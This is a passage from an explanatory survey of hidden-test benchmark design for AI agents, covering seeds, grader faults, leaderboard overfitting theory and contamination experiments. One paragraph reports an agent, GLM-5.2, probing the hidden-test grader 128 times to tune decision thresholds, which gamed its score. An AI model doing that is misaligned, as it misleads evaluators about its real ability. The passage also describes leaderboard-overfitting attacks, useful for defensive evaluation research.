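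The benchmark's own checks could not catch this because the reference solver used the same function as the evaluator. When the generator made the hidden case, the solver gave the wrong section, the evaluator accepted it, and the case passed, as the public case had. The 328 trial draws relied on the same solver, so they were no more likely to reveal the fault. Trashchenkov had checked evaluators against answers worked out by hand for only three families, and this was not one of them.

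Codex and Cursor have no infeasible answers in the table, so the hidden scores there must be from after the correction or from another draw.

Trashchenkov recommends inspecting any task that every agent fails in the same way, because the task may be defective. Such inspections had already exposed several faults in the task descriptions, including unstated conventions and comparisons that rejected acceptable answers. But agents can also fail a sound task because they share a weakness. Trashchenkov inspected the public charging schedule, for example, and concluded that the task was sound. The rule becomes less useful as tasks get harder, because agents then fail many sound tasks together.

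The rule also depends on access to individual answers. Trashchenkov could compare the three agents' answers, while an outsider with only the totals from the hidden test would have seen only that each agent missed a case. The outsider could still have found the error by reading the public evaluator, or by generating new cases and looking for ones where several agents agreed with each other but not with the grader.

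Another way to reduce this risk is to make the correct answer independent of a solver. *A²utoLPBench* (2026) does this for linear programs, problems such as finding the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a set of requirements. Each problem comes with a certificate, a set of values that proves by simple arithmetic that the stated answer is the best one, so a faulty solver cannot corrupt the answer key. But a certificate only proves that an answer is right for the given equations, so it would not have caught the indicator error, where the equations described the line wrongly.

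### Reserved seeds and secret seeds

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) divides each task among three agents. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor edits the files, and a verifier decides whether the result is acceptable. Each agent works in a separate container, an isolated environment with only the files and tools for its role.

The benchmark has 851 task templates, each with requirements, starting files and a grading script. Each template's generator uses a seed to write a folder of files, called the workspace, and the same seed produces byte-for-byte identical files on any machine. Different seeds change details such as configuration values, the names of data fields and the locations of bugs, but the general structure and difficulty are meant to stay the same.

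Kim and colleagues release seeds 0 to 2 of TeamBench and reserve seeds 5 and above for a hidden leaderboard, though the benchmark's website gives the public range as 0 to 4. The reserved seeds are not secret under either range, because anyone can enter 5 in the public generators.

The policy's real protection comes from having the leaderboard software pick new seeds when someone submits an agent, using a random state that only the leaderboard has. This works less well if there are few possible seeds, because an outsider could prepare for all of them. *DreamBench-SWE* avoids this problem by drawing its hidden strings from a cryptographic random-number generator, which is designed to be unpredictable.

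*A²utoLPBench* relies more on new seeds than on secret ones. It argues that if a seed range is chosen after a model's training ended, problems drawn from it cannot have been in the training data. This is true provided nobody had already generated and published problems from the same range. However, a developer could still generate the problems and train its next model on them, which is why TeamBench's operators also need secrecy.

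It is unclear how TeamBench's hidden test fits with its submission process. According to the website, contributors submit a file of results from their own runs, and the example command uses seed 0. Contributors therefore have to know the seeds. To keep the test hidden, the operators would have to run the agents themselves, or at least withhold the seeds until the agents were final.

The current TeamBench leaderboard does not appear to include any hidden scores. According to the website, nobody has publicly evaluated the instances from seed 5 upward. This is unfortunate because TeamBench has much more room than the power benchmark for a gap between public and hidden scores. Its best result is a 37.8% pass rate, from a team running Claude Opus 4.7.

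Picking new seeds for each submission also gives entrants different instances, which could affect the ranking. Kim and colleagues tested 27 teams, each a different assignment of three models to the three roles, on 25 tasks with three seeds each. The rankings from different seeds had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order. In 28.9% of the combinations of team and task, the result changed between pass and fail from one seed to another. Some of this variation probably comes from the models' own randomness, and many of the teams were close in ability. Still, if each entrant got a separate draw, the ranking would depend partly on the draws. Scoring everyone on one hidden draw, as in a contest round, avoids this.

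### How much a new seed changes

Kim and colleagues compared hidden and public workspaces for 50 tasks. In 72% of the hidden workspaces, every file differed from its public counterpart, but a file counts as different if a single character changes. The workspaces were still very similar, with a mean Jaccard similarity (the shared content divided by all the distinct content in either version) of 0.71. If the unit were lines, two versions of a 100-line file with that similarity would share about 83 lines. The standard deviation was 0.23, so some pairs must have been almost identical and others quite different.

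A seed can still be useful when overlap is high. Moving a bug may change only two lines and still cause a model that has memorised where to make the repair to fail. Conversely, a generator could rename every variable without changing the problem. The similarity score doesn't measure whether the problem has changed.

The distinction matters most for the 650 templates that Kim and colleagues adapted from public GitHub bug reports. These templates make up 76% of the benchmark and come from widely used projects, including Django, NumPy and Keras. One concerns a bug in how Django combines database queries. A new seed could change the names and values around the bug, but not its cause or the idea behind the repair. If the project has published its fix, the derivative route therefore remains available with any seed.

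A real bug is also harder to move than an invented one because it depends on how the surrounding code works. Putting it elsewhere would usually mean writing a different bug. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that seeds "do not eliminate semantic contamination", in which a model remembers the idea of a solution without the exact text. According to the website, a handful of the GitHub templates have no seed variation.

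The published counts suggest that the GitHub templates have had little testing under different seeds. The full set of 851 templates has only 931 released instances, so at least 771 templates must have only one. The total would be exactly 931 if each of the 30 data-science templates and 10 incident-response templates had three instances and every other template had one. If this inference is right, each GitHub template has a single released instance.

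The leaderboard depends less on these templates than the full benchmark does. At most 19 of the leaderboard's 90 tasks come from the two categories that contain nearly all the GitHub material. Most of the others come from templates that Kim and colleagues wrote themselves. These usually have no outside fix that a model could have memorized, so a new seed should offer more protection.

New seeds can also break a task. Trashchenkov's generator tries to solve every draw before accepting it, but Kim and colleagues describe no such check for each new seed. Earlier agent runs gave them evidence that the grader accepts a correct solution for 58 of the 90 leaderboard tasks, but only for the instances in those runs. A new seed could change a bug's location or a field name and produce a workspace that the grading script handles wrongly. An automatic check would be harder to build for these software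 tasks than for the power benchmark, where one formula solves every version of the short-circuit task. The author of a software template would have to write code that repairs the workspace for any seed.

| | Power Systems Agent Benchmark | TeamBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the seed varies | Network values, weather and load data, fault locations | Configuration values, field names, bug locations |
| What stays fixed | The task family, the method needed and the grading rules | The template's structure and, for GitHub tasks, the underlying bug and the idea behind its repair |
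| What is published after a run | Answers, results and logs for public cases; only totals for hidden ones | Per-task records of the main experiments; full transcripts are planned |
| What the authors concede | Agreement between solver and evaluator does not prove the physics right; 41 cases give a fragile ranking; a disclosed seed is spent | Seeds do not remove semantic contamination; a few GitHub templates do not vary |

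## What theory says a hidden draw can guarantee

A score on hidden cases estimates performance on the whole task family. The estimate can be wrong because of an unlucky draw, or because developers knew something about the hidden cases. Researchers studying reinforcement learning and data-science competitions worked out most of the relevant theory between 2011 and 2015. The theory applies to agent benchmarks with few changes, although some of its guarantees require far more hidden cases than these benchmarks have.

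### Scoring on a distribution of environments

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) describes a weakness in how the field tested its agents, programs that learn by trial and error in a simulator. One standard test is Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a steep hill. Designers had the simulator, so they could keep adjusting a program until it did well on that one hill. In the extreme case, a designer could write the best driving strategy into the program, which would then beat every program that had to learn one. Whiteson and colleagues call tailoring a program to its test environment "environment overfitting" and think it is usually unintentional.

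They propose testing each program on many environments drawn at random. They define a generalized environment G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. In a helicopter contest of this kind, the wind changed from trial to trial, and the program had to adapt in flight. A companion paper, *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, calls such domains "parameterized problem generators", which also describes the courier generator.

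Whiteson and colleagues showed why the random draw matters by comparing two versions of a learning method, one that needed to know the range of its sensor readings in advance and one that worked out the range as it ran. On a single environment, a designer can find the range by experimenting, so the adaptive version has no advantage. The researchers made random variants of three standard tests, tuned both versions on 25 environments and tested them on 100 new ones. The adaptive version clearly performed better, and it roughly matched a third version that was given the correct range for every environment.

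They distinguish two ways of running such a test. In the open methodology, designers know G and can draw as many practice environments as they like, and the evaluator then draws new ones for the test. A benchmark with a public generator and a private seed works this way. In the secret methodology, designers get a fixed set of practice environments and never see G.

Keeping G secret adds protection when G only approximates the conditions that matter, because a designer who knows G can exploit its peculiarities, which Whiteson and colleagues call uncertainty overfitting. But a neutral party then has to run the evaluation and keep G hidden for as long as anyone wants to compare systems. Whiteson and colleagues consider this feasible for a competition but probably infeasible for comparisons over many years. The US standards agency NIST has taken on a similar role. In July 2026 it announced a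 program that tests models on datasets their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Under the open methodology, specialising in G is legitimate. Whiteson and colleagues call a program "fit" if it does well on the target distribution by sacrificing performance in other environments, and "overfit" only if it does well on the test by sacrificing performance on the target distribution. A model trained on generated courier cases is therefore fit if the score is meant to measure skill at the courier problem, but overfit if it is meant to measure skill at optimisation in general.

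### The seed as a key

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, while replacing the cipher requires new equipment and training. Publishing the method also lets outsiders look for weaknesses in it.

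In a benchmark, the generator corresponds to a cipher's method and the seed to its key. If the seed leaks, the operator can pick another and draw again, but if the benchmark depended on a secret generator, a leak would force the operator to write a new one. The analogy is imperfect because a developer can use a public generator to make practice material, while knowing how a good cipher works doesn't help an eavesdropper read messages.

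A seed, like a cryptographic key, has to be hard to guess. Otherwise, someone who has one hidden case can run the public generator with every possible seed until the output matches, then use that seed to reproduce every other case drawn from it. In the power benchmark, the companies that host the models receive hidden cases.

Suppose the seed is a 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities, and the generator takes one millisecond per seed. Trying them all takes about 50 days on one processor core and just over an hour on 1,000 cores. With a 128-bit seed, the same 1,000 cores would need about 10²⁵ years. The extra length helps only if the operator picks the seed at random and the generator uses all 128 bits. Small consecutive seeds, such as those TeamBench reserves, take no effort to try, and a seed based on the evaluation date would be only slightly harder to find.

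A long seed also doesn't help when a family has only a few distinct instances, like the power benchmark's damaged-section family, because an attacker can ignore the seed and list the instances. Gallego found a similar limit when hiding settings for GPU kernels. One hidden setting was a 256-bit hash width. Removing it from the prompt was not enough, because that width is a public standard and models wrote special code for widths like this from general knowledge.

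Gallego also proves that, in general, programs that cheat by recognising particular configurations can inflate their scores less as the most likely configuration becomes less probable. An operator should therefore count distinct instances as well as seeds, for example by drawing a few thousand cases from each family and checking how often they repeat.

### More families or more draws

Even if nobody can guess the hidden cases, the score depends on which ones the operator happens to draw. Suppose a benchmark has F families and the operator draws m cases from each. The variance of the average score is

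$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{F\,m}$$

where σ_B² is the between-family variance, or how much an agent's true average differs from one family to another, and σ_W² is the within-family variance, or how much its score differs between cases from the same family. If the agent runs once per case, the within-family variance also includes the agent's own randomness. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

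The power benchmark has 41 families. Nobody has published its variances, so this example assumes a variance of 0.03 between families and 0.02 within them. With one draw per family, the standard error is √(0.05/41), or about 0.035. Eight draws per family reduce it only to about 0.028 and require eight times as many runs. More draws shrink only the within-family term, so the standard error would still be 0.027 with unlimited draws. Doubling the number of families to 82, with one draw each, would reduce it to 0.025.

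*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found this pattern in a mathematics benchmark with 100 templates and 20 instances of each. The standard error of a model's accuracy in one language was 2.29 percentage points. Going from 10 to 20 instances per template had reduced the error by only 3%, and adding more instances could reduce it by at most another 3.4%. Halving the error would take about 400 templates. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on language teaching, differences between tasks made up 85% to 92% of the variance.

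More draws help more when the instances of a template differ greatly in difficulty. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure computer networks, differences between instances account for 33.0% to 85.7% of the score variance, with a median of 56.7%. At the median, going from one draw to eight would cut the standard error by about 29%, compared with 19% in the power example. At 85.7%, it would halve the error. An operator can estimate both variances from a trial run with two or more draws per family, and use them to decide whether to write new families or draw more cases from the old ones.

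The between-family term drops out entirely if the score is only meant to describe the F families in the benchmark. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns a wider population of similar questions. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) takes the narrower view and counts only the variation within each task. For the power example, the choice makes a large difference:

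| Draws per family | Standard error for a wider population of families | Standard error for these 41 families only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| Unlimited | 0.027 | 0 |

The ±0.008 figure therefore applies only to these 41 task families. An operator making a claim about an agent's ability in power engineering needs to report the larger figure, and even that assumes the families resemble a random sample from the field.

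Comparing two agents on the same hidden cases is easier. A family that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the between-family variation.

### How scores reveal a hidden set

These calculations assume that developers chose their agents without any information about the hidden cases. Every published score gives them a little information, even if the cases stay private.

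Suppose developers choose k programs before the draw, and the operator runs each on n independent hidden cases, scoring each case between 0 and 1. The probability that any program's average score differs from its true value by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 4,000 cases, one program's score will be within 2.1 percentage points of its true value with 95% confidence. For 1,000 programs at once, the margin is only 3.6 points, because it depends on k only through the logarithm of k.

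The guarantee fails if developers adapt later submissions to earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a competition in which the hidden answers are a list of zeros and ones:

1. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses. Each gets about half the answers right, some slightly more and some slightly less.
2. The attacker keeps the lists that scored at least 50%.
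3. For each position, the attacker takes the majority vote of the lists that remain and submits the result.

Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), although the attacker has learned nothing about the problem. In a simulation with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score, the final list did well on those 4,000 but stayed at about 50% on the other 8,000.

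Agents can exploit scores in this way during a single task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which GLM-5.2, while building a classifier, wrote a script that sent different decision thresholds to the evaluation service and kept those with the highest accuracy on the hidden test. The log recorded 128 calls to the grader. The classifier was legitimate, but much of its reported advantage came from fitting the thresholds to the test.

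The damage depends on how much information each answer carries. Gallego proves that after k bits of feedback, a measured score overstates the true one by no more than

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

except with probability β, where N is the number of hidden cases and scores run from 0 to 1. With 100 hidden cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.14 before any feedback. Ten answers of one bit each, such as "better" or "not better", raise it to 0.23. Keeping the margin to 0.1 after those ten answers takes about 530 hidden cases. Gallego's own system returned detailed measurements, and it would need about 67,000.

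### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to answer many questions about a hidden set without giving much of it away. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a public training set as well as a hidden holdout set. For a benchmark with a published generator, the training set could simply be a large number of public draws. When someone submits a program, the algorithm works as follows:

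1. It computes the program's average score on the public cases and on the hidden ones.
2. It checks whether the two averages differ by more than a threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If they don't, it returns the public average. The entrant learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they do, it returns the hidden average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget B.
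5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers nearly independent of any single hidden case, a property called differential privacy, so an entrant cannot gradually fit a program to particular cases. To keep k answers within τ of the true values with probability 1 − β, the number of hidden cases must be of the order

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(k/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}$$

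The required number grows only with the logarithm of k, so the operator can answer very many submissions as long as few of them overfit the public cases.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with random labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. An analyst picked 500 of 10,000 variables by checking them against both the training set and a holdout of 10,000 examples. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same holdout. When the analyst could access the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

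However, the experiment used smaller thresholds and less noise than the proof requires, and the proof's constants are very large. The theorem requires about 1.4 million hidden cases to answer 100 submissions to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. An agent benchmark with 41 or even 1,000 cases can use the procedure, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt observed that a leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, because entrants mainly want to know the best score so far. Their mechanism, the Ladder, publishes a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a set margin η, only if it beats the previous best by η. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. If the best score is 0.80 and the margin is 0.01, a submission that scores 0.806 gets 0.80, and one that scores 0.823 gets 0.82.

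A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.01 at most about 100 times, so nearly all the answers are repeats. That limits how many different sequences of answers an entrant could receive, and hence how many different programs the entrant could submit in response. Blum and Hardt apply the ordinary bound to all of those programs at once. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score is, with high probability, at most of the order

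$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 4,000 hidden cases, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises this bound by about 13%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase lets an entrant using the voting attack inflate their score about ten times as much. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if entrants choose every submission in advance.

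The Ladder seems to do little harm to honest entrants. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets the margin by a significance test, and the top of the ranking hardly changed. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), AI research agents that saw only whether each attempt was an improvement did about as well on all eight datasets as agents that saw full scores.

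The protection weakens if one developer enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden cases sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The protection also weakens if the leaderboard has several rankings, because a submission that sets no overall record may still set one on a single task. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that if users may weight the criteria as they like, the number of cases needed in the worst case can grow with √k instead of log k, even when the number of criteria is only on the order of log k.

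They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by using the scores to combine two existing models into one that looked better than it was. The combined model came first on the reused test but not on fresh questions in an average of 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard published only new overall records. That average rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard published task-level results for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. This supports Trashchenkov's decision to publish only totals for hidden cases.

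The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a costly agent benchmark is likely to accept. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of over 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting from ordinary use. The theory shows what a determined entrant could do, but it is still unclear how often normal development causes similar overfitting.

### Why fresh draws reset the leak

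Both mechanisms are meant for people who cannot easily get more data. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by Dwork and colleagues, describes the conservative alternative of using new samples for every question. The amount of data needed then grows in proportion to the number of questions, which is a serious problem when each sample is a patient but not when it is a courier case that the operator can generate from a new seed.

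A fresh draw restores the ordinary bound because old scores contain no information about random choices the operator has not yet made. Entrants' programs are therefore independent of the new set, however much entrants learned about the last one. In the example with 100 hidden cases, the margin falls back from 0.23 to 0.14. Leakage starts again if entrants receive scores and resubmit before the next draw, so it is best to allow each entrant one submission per draw.

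A new draw resets only what entrants know about particular cases. If a developer uses past scores to find the families an agent fails and trains it on them, the improvement will carry over to every later draw. The improvement may be real, but the agent is now tuned to these 41 families, so its score is weaker evidence of how well it would do on other power-engineering tasks. Measuring that would require new families. A new draw also does little for a family with only four possible cases, since it will probably repeat an old one.

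### Whether the distribution is the right one

All these guarantees concern the average score over the generator's distribution. A large hidden draw can measure performance on the courier problem precisely, but it cannot show how well the program would work in a real city, where restaurants cluster and couriers have limited space. If the grader is wrong, as it was in the power benchmark's damaged-section task, more draws give a more precise estimate of agreement with the wrong answers.

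In one of Gallego's experiments, models optimised a kernel that sorts numbers into buckets, using data spread evenly over the buckets. Two models reached speedups of 8.36× and 6.87×, but these fell to 1.18× and 1.02× on hidden data that put most of the numbers into a few buckets. More hidden draws of evenly spread data would not have revealed this drop.

Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own experiment, where they chose the distribution to favour the adaptive program. They suggest that a designer who is unsure of the target draw the generator itself at random from a wider set, then draw several environments from it. A courier benchmark could, for example, vary how strongly the restaurants cluster. Only the draw has to stay secret, but the method may need too many trials to be practical, and the designer still has to decide which generators belong in the set.

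## Experiments on redrawn tests and on training with near-copies

Hiding the test configurations only helps if a model that has memorised public cases does worse on new ones. To check this, some researchers redraw the values in a public test and see whether scores fall. Others train a model on copies or near-copies of test items and measure how much its score rises, both on those items and on others from the same source. Most of these experiments use mathematics questions, because a question with a single numerical answer is much easier to redraw than an agent task.

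### Redrawn school mathematics

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models answered over 95% of its test questions correctly, and many people suspected that some had trained on them. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested 25 models on new versions. They turned 100 of the test questions into templates and drew 50 versions of each. Every template has a range for each number and conditions, such as divisibility, that keep the answer whole. These are some of their results:

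| Model | Accuracy on the 100 originals | Mean accuracy on redrawn versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | −11.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | +1.5 |

Most models scored lower on the redrawn questions, but the strongest models' scores barely changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names of people and objects, which had little effect. A model that recalled answers would show this pattern, because changing a name leaves the answer the same. A model that is poor at arithmetic would also show it if the new numbers are harder.

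The comparison is also noisy because, although there are 5,000 redrawn questions, there are only 100 originals. At 88% accuracy, the standard error on 100 questions is about three percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the originals as exact in their significance test, and found nearly every drop they tested significant. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) reanalyzed the results, allowing for error in both scores. It found three models significantly worse on the redrawn questions, one significantly better, and weak evidence of a drop across all the models together.

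Two of those four results, Gemma-7b's apparent loss of half its accuracy and the base Llama3-8b's apparent gain of almost 14 points, probably come from a copying error. The published table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the redrawn tests, 25.6%, with the same standard deviation, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original tests. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have identical scores on the redrawn tests.

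A later rerun supports this suspicion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a significant change in eight. Gemma-7b was not one of the eight, though the rerun would very likely have detected a real loss of half its accuracy.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the redrawn questions contain larger numbers than the originals. When they corrected for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print draws a total between 100 and 500, but the original question involves 62 toys, so the template can never produce the original question. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic. Gemma2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation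 except patterns learned in training.

### Competition problems rewritten as code

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) reported much larger drops. They rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, as code. Each problem became three functions, one to draw the inputs from a seed, one to write the question and one to compute the answer. One original problem is to find the probability that the two Es in SIXTEEN are not adjacent after its letters are shuffled. The code draws a random word of 6 to 16 letters containing two Es, and the answer for a word of n letters is (n − 2)/n. They published three sets of generated problems but kept the code private.

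GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the original problems but only 541 in the functional version, a fall of 58%. Other models' scores fell by up to 80%. A problem counts as solved in the functional version only if the model solves the original and all three redrawn versions, so a model that has memorized none of the problems and has an 80% probability of solving any version would still show a fall of 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

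But random slips of this kind probably explain little of the result. In the example, they would cause a fall of 20% with one redrawn version and 49% with three. Srivastava and colleagues found nearly the same gap with one version as with three, so the models must have failed certain redrawn problems consistently.

A model can still fail every redrawn version of a problem because those versions are harder. One original problem asks for the probability that spinning two spinners with single-digit labels gives an even two-digit product. According to the published code, a redrawn version can ask about ten-digit products of five-digit numbers, and it can add several labels to the first spinner while the text still says it has four sections. GPT-4 solved the original but answered "NO SOLUTION" to every redrawn version. Srivastava and colleagues infer that its correct answer was spurious, but a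 capable student without a calculator might also have given up on the redrawn versions. The researchers did not prompt the models to work step by step, and they expect better prompting to shrink the gap.

### Newly written problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, matched difficulty more carefully. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K without help from a language model. They matched the number of solution steps and discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too.

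They then tested in three ways whether the new problems matched the old ones. People who looked for the one new problem among four old ones found it 21.8% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

The most affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Several families, including Phi and Mistral, showed a drop at almost every size, while the leading models showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But memorisation did not mean that a model lacked the skill, since Phi-2 lost six points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

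Testing older models is the most useful part of this design, because if a model that cannot have trained on the test scores differently on the two sets, the sets must differ in difficulty. But models as old as GPT-2 solve few problems in either set, so a difference in difficulty could go unnoticed.

Trashchenkov's power benchmark may already have a better baseline of this kind. The three agents from June 2026, which had probably never trained on it, did slightly better on the hidden cases than on the public ones. If a later agent does clearly better on the public cases, it is unlikely to be because the hidden ones are harder.

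### Telling recall from difficulty in newer tests

A model's wrong answers can also show whether it was recalling a memorised answer. *GeoLaux* (2025), a geometry benchmark, used Gemini 3 Pro to change the numbers in 159 problems, and people checked the results. Scores did not change significantly, and the models almost never gave the answer to the original problem. A model that had memorised the originals would have done so often. An operator with a generator can make the same comparison without extra work because it already has the answers to the public cases. In the short-circuit example, an agent that answers 12.1 kiloamperes when the new answer is 10.1 has very likely recalled the public case.

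*MemoReason* (2026) is designed to separate the two effects. It replaces the real entities in documents with invented ones and asks models questions about the altered documents. The replacement changes the answers to some questions but not others. All nine models did significantly worse on the questions whose answers changed. On the rest, the results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Both groups require the model to read an unfamiliar document, but memory gives the wrong answer only when the answer has changed.

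Rewording has less predictable effects. *RePro* (2026) rewrote MATH problems and used formal proofs to check that the new answers were correct. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest problems, but some models improved, often because the new wording was clearer. The loss barely correlated with how much the text or numbers changed.

A faulty change to the questions can alone cause a drop in scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant clauses to questions, such as one saying that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. They did not release those questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 similar clauses, of which GPT-5.5 judged only 117 truly irrelevant. With all 945, the drop was about as large as in the 2024 study. With the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most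 two points, which could be due to chance. A second auditing model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

Anyone who adds clauses to a template to test for distributional contamination has to audit the clauses first, because an ambiguous clause also lowers the scores of models that have learned the skill.

### Models with a known dose of test data

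None of these studies could establish what the models had trained on. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, avoided this problem by training their own models, which had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and mixing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training text. With ten copies or fewer, accuracy stayed near the baseline. At about 100 copies, accuracy jumped close to the maximum. By the paper's figures, that many copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text.

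When the problems were reworded or their numbers were changed, accuracy fell to between 0.00% and 0.04%, even for models that had trained on 316 copies. The redraw completely exposed the memorisation, but this was an easy case because models this small can barely do mathematics and could score only by recall. A larger model could recall some answers and work out others, so its drop would be smaller and harder to interpret.

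Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, or how poorly a model predicts the text of the reference solutions, and found that a few copies of the test set had an effect that did not show up in accuracy. They estimated the lowest loss that unlimited training on clean text could reach. Almost every model whose training data included even one copy of the test set had a lower loss than that.

Later training could hide the contamination, and additional fresh text diluted its effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test-set loss for models trained on fewer than ten copies but raised it for those trained on more. The loss on renumbered problems fell in 14 of 17 conditions, so the heavily contaminated models seem to have forgotten their copies while learning to solve new problems.

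They also found a way to check for contamination without new questions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy at low contamination and cut it by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination. One wrongly sampled word can throw the model off a memorised solution, and a long solution has more places for this to happen. For the largest model with 316 copies, this change removed about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it at 400 tokens. Anyone who can set a model's temperature could run this check. It would probably miss a model that remembers the idea of a solution and writes it out anew, which is the more likely problem in long agent tasks.

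### How many levels an agent needs

A developer with the generator can train a model on so many instances that it learns what they have in common and does not need to memorise any of them. OpenAI researchers studied this in 2019 with CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are built by a seeded generator. They trained agents on a fixed number of levels and tested them on new ones. Agents with fewer than about 4,000 training levels did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and a gap remained even at 16,000. In Procgen, the researchers' 2020 set of 16 generated games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

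These numbers come from small networks that learned from pixels, and a language model that already knows the subject may need far fewer examples. But they show when redrawing a test works. A model trained only on TeamBench's three public seeds is like an agent trained on three levels, and a fourth seed may well expose the overfitting. If the developer instead runs the public generator 10,000 times and trains the model on the results, a new seed will probably not reveal that training.

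### Training on near-copies

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on reworded test items raises scores on those items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) asked whether scores also rise on test items that have no copy of any kind in the training data. They call a training item and a test item semantic duplicates if their wording differs but learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second.

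First they looked for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were duplicates. Every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. Standard filters for test data, all applied together, removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

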